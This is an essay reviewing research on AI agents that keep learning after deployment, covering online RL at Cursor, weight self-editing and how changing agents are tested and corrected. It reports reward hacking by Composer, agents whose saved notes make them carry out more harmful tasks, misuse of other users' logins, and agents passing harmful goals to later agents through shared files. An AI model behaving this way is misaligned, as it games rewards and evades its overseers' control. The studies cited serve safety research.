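In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that coding models usually learn in simulated environments. A computer running commands is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving instructions is much harder, so Cursor also trains on real sessions.

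In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if no results are significantly worse. These tests partly replace the careful checks that companies make between major releases, but they can only catch problems that somebody thought to test for.

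Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. Training improved Composer 1.5 on three measures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest. If 10% of replies had expressed dissatisfaction and the change is relative, the new share would be about 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, but they measure the effect on real users, which almost no research on in-weight learning does.

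Cursor also reports two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better reward without doing better work. In one case, Composer learned to make invalid tool requests when it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid request, so training made failed attempts less likely but didn't discourage invalid requests, which became relatively more common. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

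In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was never penalised for code it didn't write. Asking is often sensible, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too much. The share of sessions with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Both cases involve the option to do nothing and earn 0, which is also what makes Tab's reward work. Doing nothing is harmless for Tab because the programmer just keeps typing, but for Composer it meant leaving a job undone.

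Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed in real use, because users with work to do complain. If the reward captures what users want, they say, a higher reward means a better model. But in both of their examples the reward didn't capture what users wanted, and engineers had to find out why. An accounts agent that asked the manager about every unusual bill might also draw few complaints at first.

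Other developers can build a similar system with the open-source software described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*. The software trains a completion model on accepted and rejected suggestions, then releases the new version if users accept more of its suggestions than before. Because the release test uses the same measure as the training, it could miss a model that learned to make suggestions that are easy to accept but not very useful.

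### Fast and slow feedback

Code completion suits this kind of training because programmers usually react to a suggestion within seconds, millions of these reactions are available, and a bad suggestion does almost no harm. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million in each cycle.

The accounts firm has far less data to learn from. To tell whether an update has raised the agent's accuracy from 90% to 91%, by the usual statistical standards, it would need to check about 13,500 bills filed by each version, or 27,000 in total. At 400 bills a month, that would take more than five years, while Tab handles that many requests in about six seconds.

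Some results also arrive too late. The firm might learn from its auditor in December that the agent treated a cost wrongly in March. If the model had changed every five hours since then, the version that made the mistake would be about 1,300 updates old. Jackson and colleagues say that training a model on another version's behaviour is harder and more likely to reinforce a habit beyond the point where it helps.

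Reinforcement learning also needs the model to vary its behaviour so that training can compare the results. This is acceptable for code suggestions, because a programmer can ignore an odd one, but a firm can't let an agent try different tax treatments to see which ones the authorities reject.

Fast feedback can miss flaws even in programming. A programmer may accept code with a security flaw that nobody notices for months. Tracking whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure, but it still depends on someone noticing the flaw.

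Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's users usually respond within an hour, and they expect this to change as agents take on longer jobs. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work.

### Training one user's agent

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an agent that learns from its own user. It connects the OpenClaw agent to a server that runs the model and trains it on the agent's conversations. The user can keep working during training, and the server switches to the new weights between requests.

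After each action, a second model reads what happened next, such as the user's reply or an error message. It votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0), and the majority becomes the reward. If the reply also explains what to do differently, the second model turns the explanation into a short hint. Training then uses a form of self-distillation, with only the teacher given the hint. The total loss adds the two parts:

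L = L_reward + L_hint

If the finance manager replies "thanks", the agent gets only a reward. If she replies "Harlow's fee covers delivery", it also gets a hint, which can help correct the specific words it got wrong.

A misleading hint can make training unstable, so when several hints are possible, the system chooses the one that leaves the teacher's most likely words closest to the student's. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this reduced the sessions needed from 16.1 with random hints to about 12.5.

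The main test used a 4-billion-parameter model and three users simulated by another model. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Their opening messages never mentioned these preferences. The table shows the average number of sessions, over five trials, before the agent's first response suited the user three times in a row.

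| User | Training one shared model | Training a separate model for each user | Separate Mem0 notes for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Average | 10.3 | 15.0 | 15.1 |

Training was clearly faster than notes when the three users shared a model, but no faster on average when each user had a separate model, the arrangement that would suit one person or firm. The users of the shared model were also easy to tell apart, because each wanted a different kind of work. If two teachers had made the same request but wanted opposite styles, the shared model couldn't have satisfied both without another clue to who was asking.

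The preferences were also very simple. Grading counted as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens, and comments counted as friendly if they included phrases like "well done!". A user could write any of these preferences as one line of instructions, so 15 sessions is slow for both methods. Wang and colleagues point out that trained weights free up the context that notes would use, but a one-line note uses very little.

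In one experiment, scoring each step of longer tasks as well as the result raised the final score on tasks that required tools from 0.19 to 0.25. Step scores could help when results take months, but only if the judge can recognise a good step. For example, a judge that didn't know the tax rules would approve the agent's mistakes in applying them.

### What the large AI companies offer

As of November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines had not publicly documented a leading general model that updates its weights for each user as they work. Some may be testing one privately. The memory features in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save information outside the weights. A model fine-tuned for a customer stays fixed until someone trains it again.

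Cursor may be the first to offer firms models that learn from their own use, since Jackson and colleagues say it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A large software company could produce enough feedback for this, but a small accountancy firm probably couldn't. LoRA adapters would make separate weights for each organisation affordable, but Letta notes that developers designed them for training and testing a model before release, not for constant updates.

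Even with frequent updates, if Cursor moves to a different base model, it will have to train that model on users' feedback too. Composer 2 and 2.5 are both built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### Models that edit weights directly

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported another way to change a model after its release. They had GPT-6 Astra inspect the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and rewrite some of them without training. Qwen often repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. Astra traced the repetition to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

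*Like gene editing for neural networks*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), reports that Qwen's score on mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1% after the edit. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, so the edit seems to have let Qwen use ability it already had. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops, the mathematics score didn't rise significantly.

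Ordinary training can fix the same fault with little compute. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that training 4,096 weights for nine minutes on one chip reduced the loops. Astra's edit is still impressive because it needed no training and only 50 runs of the model.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes another of the MIT repairs. A small network drove a simulated car that kept stalling at a ramp. Astra changed 3.5% of the network's weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

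*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated some of the MIT experiments and found a limit that matters for learning from experience. Astra could write all 20,486 weights of a network that played the video game Breakout well. It seems to have done this by planning a set of rules and translating them into weights, since two models could turn the network back into a short program that made the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. Astra did worse at recognising handwritten digits, which is much harder to reduce to rules. Its networks got 50% of the digits right, while a simple method that compares each image with an average image of each digit got 82% and a trained network got 97%.

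Astra might therefore be able to write "courier bills are direct costs" into a small network, but a note can already hold that rule. Writing knowledge directly into weights did worst on knowledge that is hard to put into words, where weights would offer the most benefit over notes.

*IWIBench* (2026) tests whether models can write a chosen behaviour into another model's weights. Astra did best, but all its final edits changed the weight matrix that links tokens to the model's inputs and outputs. In one task, Astra had to stop a model from using the words "doctor" and "teacher". It suppressed those words, then their capitalised forms, and then had to deal with abbreviations such as "teach". Working word by word would be a poor way to teach an agent a general accounting rule.

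In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model looked for the cause of its mistakes and edited the weights responsible. Edits from two sessions significantly improved its answers to 490 problems it hadn't seen. However, every session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can build one improvement on another, as an agent working through a year of accounts would have to.

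## What work could an agent be trusted with if it kept learning?

A bookkeeper who has been at a firm for a year knows which clients dispute their bills, which suppliers send the same invoice twice, and which questions are worth interrupting the finance manager for. An agent can keep some of this in notes, but none of the tests described so far follow an agent through a year in the same job. How much this matters depends on how much the job relies on such experience and how serious a mistake would be.

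### Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that the lack of continual learning is a major reason large companies haven't handed ordinary jobs to language models. By June 2025 he had probably spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, including ones to tidy transcripts and pick clips to post. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at this work, and they didn't get better with practice. His human editors improved because they noticed small things and thought about what his audience liked. Patel thinks raw intelligence matters less to people's usefulness at work than their ability to build up context, study their own failures and keep making small improvements.

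A model can learn to some extent within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and became good once it had seen his rewrites. But by the next session it had lost what it learned. He compares writing better instructions to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, each of whom plays once and is then replaced by someone who has only read about the earlier mistakes.

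Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any office job as easily as a person does. He also estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared if AI progress had stopped in June 2025. Nobody can check that estimate because progress continued.

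Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a more gradual path. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and he expected it to be real progress. Human-level learning might then take another 5 to 10 years, a range that includes his earlier date.

Patel supported this with a story about a biologist who has to tell whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel replied that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a separate training run for every small task in every laboratory would cost more than it saved. A new employee can learn the difference from a few corrections.

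### The replies

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, according to Transformer. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

By February 2026, Amodei mainly argued that agents might not need continual learning. He told Patel that training already gives a model much broader knowledge than any person has, and that the model can learn the rest from its context. He thought these two abilities might be enough to produce most of the economic value. He still saw a "good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two. Asked when an AI would match a video editor with six months' experience on the job, he gave roughly even odds of it happening in one to three years.

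His best evidence came from programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code themselves, and he said users rarely complain that Claude is unfamiliar with their code. A new programmer might take months to understand a large codebase, while a model can read it at the start of the job. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code already records much of what a newcomer needs to learn. Both points seem right, but it's unclear how much of any other job people have written down, or could.

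Six months of work experience might fit in a long context if it were all text. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. Six months at work is around 1,000 hours, or 2 million words, which is about 2.7 million tokens. That exceeds the usual million-token window but not the four million tokens that Subquadratic advertises. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so six months of a video editor's experience would be far too large. The accounts agent's experience would fit more easily, though a model doesn't necessarily use everything in its window well. *Prosaic Continual Learning* therefore proposes combining long contexts with good summaries and detailed documentation.

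In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Patel gave up on notes too early. Patel could save a set of his rewrites and load them at the start of every essay. Patel also complained that Claude Code often undid an improvement after compaction because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason in a comment beside the code, where later sessions will see it. He also argues that the saxophone teacher in Patel's comparison could give the next student far more than a page of advice, including tools and hundreds of thousands of words of examples.

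Mowshowitz also points out that training people is expensive. American doctors spend four years in medical school after college and then several more in hospital training, and many other employees cost their employers more than they bring in for years. Few firms have put that much effort into teaching an agent. He was inclined to bet against both of Patel's dates, apparently because he expected the abilities sooner.

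*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 could learn to do most of a video editor's tasks if people gave it copious notes and as much attention over six months as they would give a new editor. This was a guess, since nobody had run the experiment. A human editor also needs less attention as the months pass, while an agent that didn't improve in this way would keep taking up as much of people's time as a trainee.

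Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's first essay that reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and at learning a lot from one example, but that both abilities were improving. He also thought that other problems, such as confusion or poor planning, usually held back programming agents in 2025, rather than an inability to learn on the job.

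### What happened in 2026

Judging by public evidence through December, Douglas's prediction did not come true. No leading general model was documented as updating its weights for each user, and Cursor updated a model that all its users shared. In August, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* described continual learning as "entirely explicit", meaning that scaffolds did it by putting text files into the context.

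On 27 October, Google published research on a "sleep" method, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. The model stops taking input for a while, moves recent information into parameters it hadn't been using, and trains on examples it generates itself. When it learned to translate several unfamiliar languages in turn, it forgot almost nothing. Google hadn't announced a product that used the method. The model that edited its own weights in November is further from practical use. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves.

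Agents did learn in 2026 under the broad definition, which includes notes. But the best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement, so calling continual learning "solved" would still be an overstatement. Patel's forecast for the year was closer, since companies released real but partial improvements, mostly under the names "memory" or "dreaming".

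The year's evidence counted more against the stronger version of Patel's bottleneck claim, that models can't become much more useful without learning on the job. Researchers often measure agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says that its author's January forecast for software tasks looked clearly too conservative by early March. Agents took on much longer tasks without any documented weight updates for individual users. This fits Greenblatt's view that other weaknesses had been holding them back.

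Time horizon doesn't measure whether an agent can improve over months in one job. In a test of self-contained tasks, the agent gets what it needs at the start of each task and is reset afterwards, so an agent that finishes a ten-hour task on Monday begins Tuesday's task with no memory of it. Two agents could have the same time horizon even if only one of them would do a firm's accounts better in December than in January.

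A long time horizon is also compatible with frequent failure. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, one with a ten-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about

600 × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ 8.7 minutes.

Real failures are less regular than this, but a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean a firm can safely leave an agent alone for ten hours.

### Which jobs need durable learning

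Suppose an agent files 200 bills with a constant error rate of 10%. It makes 20 mistakes. A second agent starts at the same rate but halves it after every 50 bills, so it makes

50 × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125) ≈ 9.4 mistakes.

The two agents do equally well on the first 50 bills, so a short trial couldn't distinguish them. On the last 50, the first agent averages 5 mistakes and the second averages fewer than one. Even if the second agent had started with a 20% error rate, it would have made slightly fewer mistakes in total than the first.

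Real agents may learn much more slowly. In the banking study, Mistral Large still failed about three-quarters of the requests on its fourth attempt, even with corrections.

A better model can sometimes replace learning. A model with a constant error rate of 4.7% would also make about 9.4 mistakes, and the firm might get one just by waiting for the next release. But the new model wouldn't have information about Harlow's contract either, so waiting helps only with mistakes that come from a lack of general ability.

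| Kind of work | Example at the firm | What it mostly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained tasks | Converting a year of ledgers to a new format | A capable model and complete instructions |
| Repeated tasks with quick feedback | Filing bills that the manager reviews each day | Notes of her corrections, or training if there is enough data |
| Roles based on unwritten local knowledge | Deciding how firmly to chase each late payer | Somebody to write the knowledge down, or durable learning |
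| Roles with rare, costly errors | Choosing the tax treatment of a large purchase | Reliable checks and a person's approval |

In 2026, agents improved most visibly at self-contained tasks, which require little memory of anything outside the task. On repeated tasks with quick feedback, notes help when a correction fits in a sentence and the same situation comes up again. Training can also work when there are millions of user reactions to learn from, as with Cursor Tab, but the firm has only 400 bills a month.

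The best argument for durable learning is that some knowledge is hard to write down. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes giving ChatGPT part of an essay he had never published. After nine paragraphs it identified him as the author, but it couldn't give a specific reason. Lee takes this as a sign that models, like people, have knowledge they can't put into words. Models acquire this knowledge mainly in training, so a model might recognise a well-known journalist's style but have no feel for how a company's finance manager likes to write to an anxious client. Putting twenty of her old letters in the context might give it that feel, which a note saying "be tactful" wouldn't. Nobody has shown how close this comes to what a model could learn from working with her for a year.

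Learning on the job is difficult because one job produces little data. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calculates that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's key-value cache grows by about 320 KB for each token it reads, while training stores about 0.075 bits per token in the weights, roughly 35 million times less. The comparison overstates the gap in what the model learns, because much of the cache is redundant, as the smaller trained caches in *Cartridges* showed. But it helps explain why a model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in context and need far more to learn it in training. Patel says the online learning models that companies have successfully released all learn one shared thing from millions of users, as Cursor Tab does.

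He imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work beside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or down, after which the model would distil what the agent learned into its weights. Distillation could provide a detailed training signal even if that one rating were the only feedback. But if the manager approved a week that contained mistakes she hadn't noticed, the model would learn those too, as in the earlier example of the uncorrected bills.

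A small firm might also find it too expensive to run a model with its own weights. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, estimates that chips run a large sparse model efficiently only when it is producing more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A big company could use a private copy that heavily, but an individual user might get less than a hundredth of that efficiency, unless the learning fitted into a small adapter.

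Learning from experience helps least with rare errors. If a certain tax problem comes up once in every 500 bills, an agent that files 200 bills has only about a 33% chance of seeing it. Even when the problem does come up, the firm would prefer that the agent not have to make a mistake to learn how to handle it.

### Competence and trust

Suppose 19 of the first agent's 20 mistakes are misfiled bills, which cost $30 each to correct, and the other is a tax error that costs $10,000. Together, the mistakes cost the firm $10,570. If learning reduces the misfiled bills to 9 but doesn't prevent the tax error, the total is $10,270. The agent makes half as many mistakes, but their total cost falls by only about 3%.

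An agent's mistakes are also easier to manage when they are predictable. If an agent gets 5% of bills wrong and all of those are foreign invoices, the firm can give the foreign invoices to a person and let the agent file the rest. An agent that gets only 2% wrong could be harder to trust if its mistakes are scattered, or if they change each time it learns something. The manager might stop checking courier bills after three good months, and then a correction about taxis could change how the agent handles them. The firm would therefore need tests after each update as well as evidence that the agent usually improves.

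A falling error rate can also make her less careful. At 10%, she finds a mistake in one of every ten bills she checks, but at 1.25% she finds one in 80, and it would be natural to start skimming. The mistakes that remain may well be the hardest to spot.

The risk is lower when errors can be undone. The agent can move a misfiled bill before the accounts close, but it may not be able to get back a payment sent to the wrong supplier. A firm could reasonably let the agent file bills on its own but have the manager approve any payments it prepares. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about taxes, where a person or another AI can check the work in parts. He also says human accountants set a low standard. His own, at a prestigious firm, once left out his city tax, and he noticed only because he looked at the forms.

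An agent with modest abilities can do useful work under these conditions, even where they rule out a very capable one. For example, if nobody can check a decision until the auditor arrives in December, the agent's good record on bills is weak evidence that it should make that decision alone.

### Learning shared across copies

People can pass on only part of what they learn at work. Patel's most ambitious claim is that copies of an AI could combine everything they learn, so that one model would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. He thinks such a model might quickly become superintelligent without further algorithmic advances.

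Agents can already share text through a common memory store, so a courier rule that one agent saves can be available to the others the same day. Combining weight changes from thousands of different jobs is much harder, because the changes may conflict. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that agents could send their experience back to a central model, which would train on it in batches.

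Sharing would help most with problems that are rare in any one place but similar everywhere. If 1,000 firms each processed 200 bills, their agents would see the once-in-500 tax problem about 400 times and could learn a treatment that applied to all the firms. However, the agent would learn nothing about Harlow's contract from the other 999 firms, so sharing would do little for the local knowledge that Patel's original argument was about.

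In December 2025, Patel expected the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next 1,000 to learn less, perhaps following a power law. Under a power law, going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 would cut errors by the same proportion as going from 100,000 to a million. He therefore didn't expect the first company with continual learning to leave the others behind. By August 2026 he put more weight on the opposite effect, in which the best model attracts the most valuable work and improves faster because of it. Both effects could be real, and without a deployed example we can't tell which would be stronger.

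Shared learning also spreads mistakes. A thousand agents with the same updated weights could all misread a tax rule in the same week, which two bookkeepers at different firms rarely do. Patel and Goedecke both worry that users could deliberately plant harmful behaviour in a shared model.

Pooled learning could speed up AI research if the copies were researchers and learned from each other's experiments. But Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn on the job as humans do, and the faster research to then produce better ways of learning. He gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date.

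Patel finds this very implausible, because automated researchers that lack a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. Lee has a similar doubt about AI scientists, since human scientists form hunches as they watch their experiments and an agent with frozen weights has no reliable way to do the same. But an automated researcher could test thousands of training methods and keep the best one without learning like a child. Greenblatt guesses that AI will fully automate AI research before it matches the best human learners.

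A little evidence supports that order. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #193* reported that Anthropic had warned, in the filing for its share sale, that AI might "imminently" be dramatically accelerating the company's progress, by the company's own definition. Such filings list things that might happen, so the warning is weaker evidence than a measurement. Still, Anthropic gave it when no leading model was known to learn on the job by updating its weights.

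An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could have very large effects. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, enough for over 3,000 lifetimes. He adds that the change might be slower if learning from as few examples as a person needs took much more computation per example than a brain uses.

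## How can an agent that keeps changing be tested and corrected?

The accounts agent could pass every test in March and still file bills badly in June because of something it learned since. Developers normally test one version of a model and release that version. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a researcher's conference talk, notes that many methods for evaluating and aligning models (getting them to behave as intended) assume the model stays the same. If an agent keeps learning, the firm has to keep testing it and needs a way to undo lessons that turn out badly.

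### Why test results go out of date

Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that the tests miss, independently of the other updates. The chance of at least one such fault after n updates is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 updates. At one update every five hours, as with Cursor's Composer, that takes three weeks. If better tests cut the chance per update to 0.1%, the risk after 100 updates would be 9.5%, and it would take about 30 weeks to reach 63%.

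Real updates aren't independent. A later update may repair an earlier fault, or a badly chosen reward may push every update in the same wrong direction.

An agent can also change a lot without any single update looking faulty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that refuses some requests about security flaws. Users object, many with good reason, such as testing their own company's systems. If training rewards the assistant for satisfying users, it may gradually learn to give in whenever someone objects. The results of refusal tests run before its release would then be out of date.

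Until now, developers have been able to do their safety work after a model has learned most of its abilities. If an agent learns on the job, that learning comes after the safety work and reinforces whatever the job rewards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a LessWrong series, calls this the loss of a "last-mover advantage". The post compares the agent to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time.

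The post also suggests that an agent might notice a conflict between two of its goals, settle it with a simpler principle and save the conclusion. Copies of the agent that share a memory could then adopt the conclusion too. No experiments support this argument, and the post acknowledges that several other researchers doubt agents will reflect on their goals in this way.

The agent is hard to test before release because its behaviour may depend on months of connected notes. Testers could invent a large memory for it, but they would struggle to reproduce the way one real event leads to another. They could instead test copies of the agent at intervals during use, which costs more.

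One reader said the post should have covered wireheading, in which an agent interferes with its own reward instead of doing its work. The post's response agreed but called wireheading less central, because a model could also do this in ordinary training and a learning agent doesn't necessarily have access to its reward. The reader also suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do. For example, a note that "the manager never checks bills under $50" would be worth investigating. But this evidence would become less reliable if the agent learned that someone was reading its notes.

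### How experience changes safety behaviour

Harmless experience can make an agent more likely to do harmful things, even when its weights are fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up notes from ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated home. They then gave the agents harmful tasks, with the three most relevant notes in context at each step. When the notes came from a fixed set of past tasks, all seven models carried out more harmful tasks on all three safety tests.

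Longer prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so for comparison the researchers replaced the notes with other text of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that agents carried out when they kept adding notes as they worked.

| Model and test | Without notes | With notes | With other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, websites | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, websites | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
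| DeepSeek-V3.2, websites | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o, home | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, home | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, home | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |

The extra text had little effect, so the content of the notes must explain most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues think the notes encouraged agents to act because they recorded how to finish tasks but never when to refuse one. Some of the increase came from greater competence. In 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases in the simulated home, the notes mainly helped the agent format its commands properly. Adding records of refusals to the memory limited the harm, but the agents then completed fewer ordinary tasks.

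In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a larger change in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before it spent three rounds fixing software bugs and saving strategies, and 54.4% afterwards. The share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to only 66.9%.

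The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so chance could have affected the size of the drop, but the logs make this explanation plausible. A firm that tested its agent once a month could miss a change like this for weeks.

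Training on self-generated tasks also made models less safe. Shao and colleagues tested a method in which a model writes coding problems and learns by solving them. Safety fell in every model they tested, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. They tracked two models over 200 training steps and found that the decline was gradual. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

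A stored preference can affect unrelated work. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 105 scenarios in which a memory suggested a trait of the user, such as impatience or being careful with money. The models chose worse settings for their tools in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. An accounts agent that remembers the manager's dislike of long reports might likewise check fewer invoices. The researchers refined these scenarios to expose the problem, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower.

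Agents' values don't always change, however. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave models personas with particular values and compared each persona's first two simulated conversations with its whole history. By the stricter measure, values shifted in 1.9% of personas with GPT-4o and 6.4% with a small Gemma 4 model. These personas only talked, whereas the agents in the other experiments saved lessons about how to succeed at tasks. Most models in these studies were fairly old by late 2026, so newer ones may respond differently.

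### When several people share a memory

A correct note can cause mistakes if the agent uses it for the wrong person. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a hospital user who tells an agent that "last year" means the past 12 months, which the agent saves. When a colleague asks how many patients there were last year, meaning the calendar year, the agent answers 2 instead of 0.

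Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions and tested GPT-4o on related tasks for other users. GPT-4o could do these tasks correctly without the shared memory, but the conventions caused it to fail in 57% of attempts in a simulated office chat, and in 60% and 71% with two hospital databases. The cases were designed to go wrong, so these rates don't measure how often this happens in normal use. But with one of the databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal, so users would have had no obvious reason to check them.

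Having a model remove personal conventions before saving each record reduced the failures to 6% in the office chat, but only to 41% and 33% with the databases. The database agent also saved its code, which still contained the convention after the model had removed it from the text. The accounts agent could make the same mistake if it cleaned up a note about Harlow but kept a spreadsheet formula that leaves out delivery charges.

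A shared memory can also contain other people's passwords. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a store of logins from 99 simulated users. The search returned somebody else's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required, but agents rarely used one. In a deliberately difficult test, the researchers removed the user's own login and presented another person's as the user's. Each of seven models then used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs.

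Stating the owner's name in each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1 when the notes were otherwise identical. Much of the misuse returned when notes gave the wrong owner's name, so the scaffold should take the name from the user's verified login instead of letting the model guess. Adding names also slightly reduced task completion when memory was accurate, by 3 to 5 tasks per model.

So and colleagues also found 29 runs in which the agent passed the benchmark's own check but used another person's account. In one, the agent bought the right earbuds with someone else's saved card. A tester who checks only whether the agent finished the job would count this as a success.

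Someone could also plant false information in the notes. If each note records its source, the firm can require a separate check before an outside document changes payment details or procedures. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that separating users' records, or checking who owns each record before the agent sees it, stopped leaks between users in a simulated test.

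The survey also describes an experiment in which agents with harmful goals saved those goals for later agents, including ones built on other models. When the researchers turned off the memory feature, some agents used shared files instead. So emptying the official memory store may not remove such goals if the agent can write elsewhere.

### Undoing what an agent has learned

How easily the firm can correct a bad lesson depends largely on where the agent stored it:

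| | Text notes | Stored activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read the change? | Yes | No, though they may be able to read the text it came from | No, they have to test the model's behaviour |
| Can they trace it? | Yes, if each note records its source | Usually to a document or session | At best to a batch of training data |
| Can they reverse it? | Yes, by restoring one note | Yes, by loading an earlier file | Yes, by removing an adapter or restoring an earlier copy of the model |
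| Can they delete one fact? | Yes, but they must also find notes based on it | Usually by rebuilding the file without it | Not reliably, except by retraining a copy that never learned it |

Suppose a firm discovers after update 100 that update 40 taught the agent a wrong tax rule. If the rule is in a note, the firm can correct that note and check any others based on it. If the rule is in the model's weights, going back to the version before update 40 also removes the 60 later updates. The firm could repeat those updates, but only if it has kept their training data, and it would have to test the result.

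If Harlow asks the firm to erase its information, the old versions kept for rollback may still contain it. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents over long periods, keeps an append-only memory, which adds new records without overwriting old ones. This helps an auditor reconstruct a decision, but a firm using such a memory would need a separate way to erase personal data. Rollback also can't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending Harlow the wrong bill.

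*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same LessWrong series, encourages research that would make text-based learning more competitive with weight updates, because people and monitoring software can read text. But according to the series, text is also easier to copy, so an agent could spread harmful instructions to other agents without copying a model's weights.

The firm has to test the agent with its notes loaded, because reading the notes isn't enough either. The notes in Zhao and colleagues' experiment were harmless, and a manager reviewing them one at a time would probably have approved them all.

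### Safeguards and their costs

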